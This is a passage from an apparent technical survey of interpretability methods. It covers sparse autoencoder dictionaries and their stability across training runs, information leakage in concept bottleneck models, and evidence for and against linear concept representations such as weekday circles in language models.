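The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer weights above zero. The dictionary vectors must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the vectors, without making the weights sparser.

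The penalty also shrinks the weights that should be large. Suppose an input contains a single concept with strength a, and the autoencoder gives it weight u. The loss is then (a − u)² + λu, which is smallest at u = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder always underestimates the concept's strength. The top-k rule avoids this by keeping the k largest weights, setting all others to zero and dropping the penalty. A third version, JumpReLU, sets a weight to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

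The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has activations, because a layer may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible if only a few concepts occur together. Take a layer with two activations and three concepts, whose vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are 120° apart. An input with only the first concept has activations (1, 0). Their dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct weights 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that networks store concepts this way, as separate directions that add up, but this may not be true.

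The sparsity rule is needed because an autoencoder with at least as many dictionary entries as activations could otherwise reconstruct everything perfectly by copying each activation separately, without finding any concepts.

### How well the dictionaries reconstruct

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that DINOv2, a large vision model, produces for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. The dictionaries had 2,000 entries, and 90% of the weights were zero. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the activations (R²) with the top-k rule and 83.9% with the sparsity penalty. Two variants of NMF that accept negative activations reached only 67.4% and 55.5%.

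A dictionary of 16,000 entries for DINOv2, trained with a variant of the method, included concepts that few analysts would have thought to test. One entry responded to the shadows of dogs, another to the edges of petals, and a third to barbers but not to their customers.

The dictionaries for language models are larger still. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,768 entries on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For Llama 3 8B they used about 131,000 entries. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports a reconstruction R² of 94% for a top-k autoencoder on Pythia-160M. The same study reached only 57% on DINOv2, far below the result of Fel and colleagues, so reconstruction depends a good deal on the settings.

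A high R² means that the dictionary keeps most of the information in the activations, but its entries may not be the concepts the network uses. For example, PCA reproduced the four patches perfectly with two vectors that each mixed stripes and grass.

### More entries, different concepts

In all of these methods, the analyst chooses how many concepts to look for. Adding a concept leaves the earlier ones unchanged with PCA, but with NMF, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can change all the vectors.

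In sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The three kinds of ocean in ACE look like a small-scale example of this. Neither the general nor the specific version is wrong, but the number of concepts an analyst counts in a layer depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes a feature unreliable. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion".

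The four patches show why training can favour this. If the dictionary gains a third entry, (2, 3, 1), for stripes on grass, the fourth patch needs one entry instead of two. With all dictionary vectors scaled to length 1, the sparsity penalty on this patch falls from (√5 + 3)λ ≈ 5.2λ to √14 λ ≈ 3.7λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. A top-k rule also saves one of its k places. But the stripes entry is now inactive on a patch that has stripes. An analyst who uses it as a stripe detector would miss this patch, and the examples on which the entry is active would not reveal the omission.

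Absorption is more common in some autoencoders than in others. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in theirs, but they say the available test may not suit the type of layer they studied.

A larger dictionary does not necessarily come closer to the directions that matter for the output. For each class of an image classifier, Fel and colleagues looked for the dictionary vector most similar to the weights that the final layer uses to score the class, with 1 being a perfect match. In ConvNeXt, the average similarity stayed at 0.17 when the dictionary grew from 512 entries to 32,000. In another network, ViT, it rose from 0.13 to 0.29.

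### Whether two training runs agree

Training starts from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. If a dictionary listed the concepts a network really uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

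Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words and had almost nothing in common with it. The lack of a feature for some concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because training with another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

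Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for those with a top-k rule. These differences may help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used penalties and smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of features shared. Vision models show the same pattern. In the DINOv2 experiments of Fel and colleagues, the methods that reconstructed best were the least repeatable. The average similarity between matched vectors was 0.54 with top-k, 0.71 with the penalty and about 0.93 for the NMF variants.

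Fel and colleagues interpret the average of 0.54 as a sign that roughly half of the concepts survive a change of seed. We can't conclude this from the average alone, because it would also be 0.54 if every vector had moved by the same moderate amount. But their interpretation is plausible, because Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups on Pythia, one of close matches and one of poor matches.

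Part of the disagreement may be unavoidable. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, notes that infinitely many dictionaries can achieve the same reconstruction and sparsity when there are more entries than activations. The patches without the plain grass are a small example, since two pairs of concepts fitted them equally well.

It is less clear how much is lost when features change between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details in the form of the text. Their vectors differed across runs but lay in the same low-dimensional subspaces.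 For example, if a network stores hue as a position in a plane, one run might describe the plane with vectors for red and green, and the next with vectors for orange and blue. Matching the vectors one by one would count this as a disagreement, although both runs found the same plane. This makes the results of Paulo and Belrose less damaging for someone who wants to know what the layer encodes overall, but they are still a problem for someone who wants to rely on one particular feature.

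### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

The archetypal sparse autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means and build the dictionary from those. A relaxed version allows each dictionary vector to move a small distance away from such an average.

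On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, while R² stayed at 89.3%. It also recovered known concepts better. This was tested with collages of four objects, such as different gems, by checking whether each type of object got its own dictionary entry. The relaxed version identified the objects with 94–96% accuracy across four vision models, compared with 81–83% for ordinary top-k autoencoders.

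*Ablating Archetypes* instead attributes the gain in stability to starting every run from the same cluster centres. The study started an ordinary top-k autoencoder's dictionary from those centres and imposed no constraint during training. On DINOv2, its measure of disagreement between runs was 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal ones, and 0.07 for ordinary ones with the fixed start. On Pythia-160M, the figures were 0.20, 0.17 and 0.11. The archetypal autoencoder also had the lowest R² on both models. On Pythia, it was 76%, against 94% for the ordinary one.

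Fel and colleagues' published code supports this explanation, since it sets the initial dictionary equal to the first cluster centres. With the same centres, a new seed does not change where the dictionary starts. Their collage test compared the method with ordinary autoencoders that lacked this start, so it cannot separate the effects of the constraint and the starting point either. A fixed start still helps other people reproduce a dictionary. But the agreement it produces is weak evidence that the data favour that dictionary over others, which is what the comparison between seeds was meant to test.

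The critics present a rival method in a concurrent paper, *Aligned Training* (2026), which reports better agreement between seeds for both penalty and top-k autoencoders. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 dictionary entries and 20 active at a time, the advantage appeared early and lasted throughout training. The study measures agreement by matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features can share one neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports nearest-neighbour scores alongside the stricter criterion of Paulo and Belrose. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same measure.

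An analyst with only one dictionary may find it more useful to know which of its features to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that stability depends heavily on the settings. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The study then predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable feature from the 64-feature setting, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active. Most of that accuracy came from crowding by neighbouring features, which reached at least 81% on its own.

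## How can a network be trained to decide through named concepts?

Probes and sparse autoencoders search a trained network for concepts, but the network may not represent the concept of interest in a form these methods can find. An engineer who knows in advance which concepts matter can instead train the network to predict those concepts first and then compute its output from the predictions.

### Two losses, three ways to train

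The idea goes back at least to face and animal recognition systems of 2009, which ordinary deep networks soon overtook in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple recipe. The engineer takes an ordinary network and resizes one layer so that it has exactly one activation per concept. Here h(x) is the list of predicted concept values, ĉ, and g, the rest of the network, computes the output from ĉ alone. Each training image needs a label c_j for every concept as well as the final label y, and there are two losses:

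concept loss: L_C = Σ_j (error of ĉ_j against c_j)
task loss: L_Y = error of g(ĉ) against y

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits h to the concept labels and, separately, fits g to predict y from the true concept labels. In use, g receives the predictions of h instead.
- Sequential training fits h first and then fits g to its predictions, so g can adapt to the mistakes h tends to make.
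- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C.

Only joint training lets the final label influence how h predicts the concepts. When λ is close to zero, joint training is similar to training an ordinary network, and when λ is very large, it is similar to sequential training.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels for the birds were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it.

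The table shows errors on test images. Knee errors are root-mean-square errors, and bird errors are percentages of wrong answers. For the standard network, which had no concept training, the concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
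| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee images, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. This is a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade. On the bird images, the bottleneck raised the error by more than six percentage points unless the final label could influence the concepts.

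A bottleneck can also protect against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for testing. The standard network got the species wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Species that share a concept such as black wings had different backgrounds in training, so the background was a poor guide to the concept.

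### Correcting a concept

A user can also overrule a bottleneck model on a single concept. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is really a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the value for that concept, and g recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, since its g had learned from true labels. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts, because its concept values matched the concepts poorly.

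High accuracy on concepts and on the task does not guarantee that corrections will work. When the researchers replaced a three-layer g with a single linear layer, both accuracies stayed similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

Corrections also reduced errors on the bird images, but the gain was large only after several corrections. The researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only if the body part was visible. They call these results optimistic because the simulation assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Another reason for caution is that the majority vote gives each species its own fixed combination of attributes, so a full set of "corrected" values would identify the species by itself. The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so the knee results are better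 evidence that corrections help.

### How extra information leaks through

A concept value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and such a number can contain more than a yes or a no. Take a bottleneck with one concept, "red wings", and two species, A and B, that both lack them. Suppose h gives A the value 0.1 and B the value 0.3, perhaps because B has a red tail. Both predictions are correct, since both are below 0.5. But if g computes

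score = 10 · (ĉ − 0.2)

the score is −1 for A and +1 for B, and its sign separates the species perfectly. A user who looks at the concept sees "no red wings" both times and cannot tell why the answers differ. Corrections go wrong as well. An expert who confirms that B has no red wings would set ĉ to 0. The score would then be −2, and the model would change its correct answer to A.

This leakage occurs in trained networks even when the concepts are unrelated to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the right answer for both concepts was always no. A second network should have done no better than guessing, but it reached 69% accuracy from the predicted probabilities.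 Small differences among these probabilities followed the shapes of the digits. The researchers used sequential training, so h leaked this information without ever receiving the odd-or-even labels.

Joint training encourages leakage in h. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models, which also had a single number in their bottleneck, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. They must therefore have graded the knee mostly from information that the concept's true value does not contain. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those expected from one concept.

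Leakage also distorts explanations of the output. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two of them were present. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck only two of the concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (the area under the ROC curve), a model using only the true values of those two could score at most 0.875, but this one scored 0.999. Each of the two bottleneck values also predicted the missing concept, with a score of about 0.75. Adding a spare activation for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the other two. The weights of such models made one concept appear more important than it was, so an analyst who read them to learn which concepts matter would have been misled.

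### Measuring the leak

Recent work defines leakage through mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be a concept's true label, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
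inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the red-wings example, the true label is always "no", so it provides 0 bits of information about the species. If both species are equally common, the predicted value provides 1 bit, so the task leakage is 1 bit. There would be inter-concept leakage if the predicted value provided more information about red tails than the true red-wings labels do.

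These quantities can only be estimated, because Ĉ is usually continuous and may have many dimensions. Parisini et al. and Makonnen et al. each proposed ways to estimate them in 2025. A cruder alternative is to train a probe on the concept values and compare its accuracy with the accuracy the true concepts allow.

### Closing the leak

The obvious remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before g receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 study, tested these "hard" concepts on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with graded values but fell to about 50%, as it should, with hard ones. But rounding discards uncertainty about a concept. To keep some of it, the study ran the concept network repeatedly with random units switched off and averaged the rounded values. Accuracy stayed near 50%, whereas averaging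 the unrounded values let information leak.

Hard concepts do not always stop leakage. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and the bird models have 112 such values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of hard concepts defined at random could capture a good deal about a set of digit images. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. In the bird experiments in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), a bottleneck with hard concepts identified 67% of the species correctly, compared with 73% for one with graded concepts.

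Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss for information that the concept values share. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this only for concepts believed to be independent. Many real concepts are not independent. For example, birds with black wings often have black tails, and a penalty that forced the two values to be independent would make at least one of them less accurate. Even independent values can each mix several concepts.

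Concept whitening, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, transforms a layer so that its dimensions are uncorrelated, then rotates the latent space until chosen axes line up with examples of chosen concepts. The other axes remain free for whatever else the task requires. But uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If z is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then z and z² are uncorrelated, although z determines z². Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to recognise digits below 4, with axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2". They could predict each of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from any of the latent dimensions. Part of the reason is that each axis in an image network is a whole map of activations. The standard purity check reduces this map to one number, but later layers receive all of it.

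### A vector for each concept

When a network receives too few concepts to solve its task, it needs some of the extra information that all these remedies treat as a fault. A residual channel can supply it by letting some activations bypass the concepts and go straight to g. This restores accuracy but weakens the user's control. In 2022 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, correcting concepts had little effect on the accuracy of models with such a channel, since g could get much of the information it needed through the channel.

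Their alternative, the concept embedding model, makes each concept's own representation larger. From the image, the network computes two vectors for every concept, c⁺ for its presence and c⁻ for its absence. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p that the concept is present. The final layer then receives the mixture

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

If p is 0.1 but an expert knows the concept is present, she can set p to 1, which changes c to c⁺. To prepare the network for such corrections, training replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time. For the birds, each vector had 16 entries, so the final layer received 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

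The concept embedding model identified bird species with 77% accuracy, against 73% for both the graded bottleneck and a network of the same size without concept training. The researchers also built a harder task from photographs of faces, in which eight attributes defined 256 classes but the models had labels for only six of the attributes. Accuracy was 31% for concept embeddings, 25% for the graded bottleneck and 27% for the network without concept training. Concept embeddings also responded well to corrections, and a few wrong corrections hurt them less than they hurt ordinary bottlenecks.

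However, p no longer accounts for the decision. The network computes c⁺ from the image, so two birds with p = 1 for "white wings" can have different vectors, and g can use the difference. An artificial task in the same study shows how much this can matter. The network had to decide whether the angle between two random arrows was less than 90°, and its two concepts were which side of a fixed line each arrow lay on. Someone who knew both concepts perfectly could be right at most 75% of the time, but the model was right 97% of the time. In the bird model, the vectors for "white wings" also formed groups by species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a sign of richer meaning, but it also means that a vector named after a wing colour contains information about species. As they suggest, this may also explain why the model tolerates wrong corrections, since even the wrong vector still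 contains clues to the answer.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores a user would see, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the concept bottleneck models themselves. They tested models trained on the majority-vote labels and models trained on each photograph's original labels.

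| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Majority vote | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Joint bottleneck | Majority vote | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 68% | 52% | 39% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per photograph | 58% | 57% | 52% |

With labels for each photograph, species predictions based only on the concept embedding model's visible scores are 15 percentage points less accurate than the model's own. A linear probe on its internal vectors closes the gap, so the missing information is in those vectors. The small gaps for the ordinary bottleneck may only reflect differences between how the probe and the model's own final layer were trained. The last column shows again that rounding can have little effect, since it removed almost none of the species information with majority-vote labels.

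### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that eliminating leakage is often the wrong goal, because concept lists nearly always lack something the task requires. A model that must distinguish reptiles from other animals without the concept "scales" can either leak or fail. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes training models to give the right answer when all their concepts are set to their true values.

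Critics object that users of a leaky model cannot reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept list prevents this in any model, leaky or not. That seems wrong when g receives only hard concepts whose values encode nothing else, because a user can then work out exactly how the model reached its answer, even if the answer is wrong because a concept was missing. A model with benign leakage loses this traceability but gains accuracy. The tradeoff may suit a radiologist who wants a good second opinion that she can correct, but it is a poor one for an auditor who has to establish what the decision depended on.

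### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Prototype networks use pieces of training images in place of named concepts. ProtoPNet, for example, compares parts of a new image with learned prototypes and computes its output from the similarity scores. Poeta and colleagues give the example of a hooked beak as a prototype for parrots. Nobody has to label concepts in advance, but a user who sees two similar beaks side by side must still work out whether they match in shape or colour. The location of the match can also mislead. Saralajew and colleagues note that positions in a deep layer need not line up with positions in the image.

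A post-hoc bottleneck reuses a trained network, which avoids training a whole network from scratch. It measures the activations along a set of concept vectors and trains a new final layer on these measurements. Because this layer replaces the old one, the concepts explain the decisions of the modified model, not those of the original. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who proposed the method, also offer a version with a residual branch, which has the drawbacks of any bypass. Kůr and colleagues classify even the version without the branch as a concept embedding model with one number per concept, because their definition of a bottleneck requires values between 0 and 1.

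Label-free bottlenecks replace the human annotators as well. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each concept fits each image. LaBo, a related method, uses the similarity between an image and a text description directly as the concept value. These methods make long concept lists easy to produce, although people can take in only a limited number of concepts. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the methods' published results still tend to be worse than those of ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists also omit something the task needs. The methods also require concepts that can be put into words and a vision-language model that recognises them, which rules out many specialist tasks.

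### Are the concept predictions correct?

A bottleneck's explanation is only as good as its concept predictions. In the bird experiments, the predictions of Koh and colleagues' models agreed with the majority-vote labels about 97% of the time. But Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only 82% of the time, because legs may be hidden, males and females may differ, and annotators make mistakes. A network that reported just what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82%. The concept embedding and joint models in the audit scored 95%, which they could reach only by recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes.

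The audit also measured how well the attributes alone identify a species. The best classifier given only the annotators' labels for each photograph was right 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck and concept embedding models achieve 73–77%. That gap is large, even though 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, since the labels are noisy and a network can detect finer differences than yes or no.

Much of the difference comes from using evidence from the whole bird. When the researchers limited each concept score to a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The networks also differed in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole drop. Joint training of the restricted network raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%, again because training on the final label shifted the concept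 values away from their meaning.

Small patches made it possible to check where the evidence for a concept came from. In the network trained on majority-vote labels, the score peaked near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is a good guide to the species, and under these labels the species determines every attribute, so the network used the head as evidence for wings and tails too. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

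The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, with almost no change in the concept scores to alert a user. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, but they explain why corrections may fail. If the "curved beak" score really tracks the species, g has learned to treat it as evidence about the species, so a correction based on the beak will not have the effect the expert intends.

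Correctness is harder to establish for label-free bottlenecks, because agreement with the vision-language model that supplied the labels does not show that the labels are right. One test is to delete the image region that shows a concept and measure how much of the concept's score remains. This requires the region's location but no concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test of this kind by Jeon and colleagues, in which label-free models kept 87–90% of the score. Most of the score must have come from the rest of the image, so a high concept score in these models is weak evidence that the network detected the concept where a person would look.

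## Is each concept a single direction in the network?

A concept vector represents a property, such as stripes, as a straight line through latent space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this is how networks generally store concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, find two claims in the hypothesis: every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the model's activations are sums of a few such representations at a time. Analysts who work with concept vectors often rely on four assumptions, which can hold or fail separately:

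- Readability: a weighted sum of the activations, v·z + b, shows whether the concept is present.
- Dimension: the concept takes up one dimension of latent space.
- Strength: the further the activations lie along v, the stronger the concept.
- Similarity: concepts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

### The evidence for each assumption

Readability has the most support. Engels and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of Othello board positions, the truth of statements, and numbers such as latitudes and birth years. Another example comes from two critics of linear probes, Crabbé and van der Schaar. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), they trained a small network on the records of prostate cancer patients to predict who would die of the disease. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. The network received the two scores that determine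 the grade, but not the grade itself. Linear classifiers still detected each grade from the network's activations with 90–100% accuracy on new patients.

The numerical examples also support the strength assumption, because a linear probe can recover birth years only if later years lie further along its vector. The evidence is weaker for yes-or-no concepts, since a photograph with a high reading for "striped" may have bolder stripes, more stripes, or something else that raises the reading.

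The classic evidence for similarity comes from word arithmetic. The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one vector can represent the change of gender in both pairs. Schwalbe reports that Net2Vec and TCAV extended this finding to concept vectors in image networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". But sinks and toilets appear in the same rooms, so the similarity may come from the surroundings.

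A successful linear probe is no evidence for the dimension assumption. The probe always returns a single vector, however many dimensions the network uses.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a network arranges the seven days of the week around a circle, in calendar order, using two activations. Monday is at (1, 0), and neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51° apart. The projection of each day onto the Monday direction is the cosine of its angle from Monday:

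Monday: 1
Tuesday and Sunday: 0.62
Wednesday and Saturday: −0.22
Thursday and Friday: −0.90

A probe that classifies a day as Monday when its projection exceeds 0.8 is always right, but the other three assumptions fail. Seven concepts share two dimensions, and an analyst who looks only at the Monday direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Tuesday's projection of 0.62 does not mean that Tuesday is 62% Monday. The vectors for Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite, although both are working days.

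Vector arithmetic also fails here. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), so adding it to any day should give the next day. Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closer to Thursday than to Friday and whose angle has moved back towards Wednesday. Going forward one day is a rotation by 51°, and adding the same vector to all seven days can't produce that rotation.

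### Superposition and the angle between concepts

Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, with unit vectors 120° apart, each active concept lowers the readings for the other two by 0.5. If all three are active, their vectors cancel out and every reading is 0, as if the input contained none of them.

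Larger layers have room for more concept directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a result from Elhage and colleagues that a space with n dimensions holds at most n perpendicular vectors, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. Two nearly perpendicular concepts interfere only slightly, but interference from many active concepts adds up. If 20 other concepts are active at strength 1, and each one's cosine similarity with v is randomly 0.05 or −0.05, the reading along v typically shifts by about 0.2.

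The angle between two vectors is therefore an unreliable sign of whether they represent related or separate concepts. The three concepts in the plane could be unrelated and still have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5, because a plane cannot hold three mutually perpendicular vectors. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) adds that a network generally has no mechanism that makes its concepts perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors also don't always represent separate concepts, since the two perpendicular axes of the weekday plane are coordinates of one circle.

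### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues use a statistical test instead of the angle. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they vary independently, as would dog breeds if each has its own direction. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

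To find such features, they grouped the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity. The sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many vectors spread around it, few of which need to be active at once, over using two vectors that must be active together, so a circle should show up as a group. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

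They also tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They trained a linear probe that maps the activations to a point on a circle, with one position for each day. They then moved this point to another day's position and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing all the activations at the day's name in the question. The models therefore use information in the circle's plane, and a single direction could not hold all of it.

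However, a model that has a circle does not always use it. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Engels and colleagues also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their search missed them.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

If a concept lies on a curve, every point on the curve might have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that describing a time as "very early" on a given day shifted its position on the circle towards the day before, and "very late" shifted it towards the day after. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

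Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week over many sentences, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activations along it in equal steps. When they moved activations in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day's average and changed rapidly between averages. The output changed more smoothly when they moved activations in layers near the output, which may explain why an earlier study found continuous behaviour there.

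Time of day lay almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Adding a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by about as much as a clock time did. In sentences that ended just before an hour, moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along the time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

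Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. This partly supports the strength assumption, even though the days share a plane.

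Activations from web text also formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that the preceding words caused in the activations for all seven days. The evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle. This finding may not apply to properties that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work. They also caution that it is not yet established that a weak response to small changes indicates a state the model normally uses.

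Gupta and colleagues list other reports of curved representations, including helices for numbers and curved shapes for a model's beliefs. They also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts on a circle but did not use the circle to compute. This need not contradict the weekday experiments, because the circle could encode which day the question mentions while the model does the addition elsewhere.

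### Concepts without a flat boundary

Readability can fail as well. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network has to separate the four classes, but nothing requires it to place the two striped animals on the same side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations are:

tiger: (1, 1)
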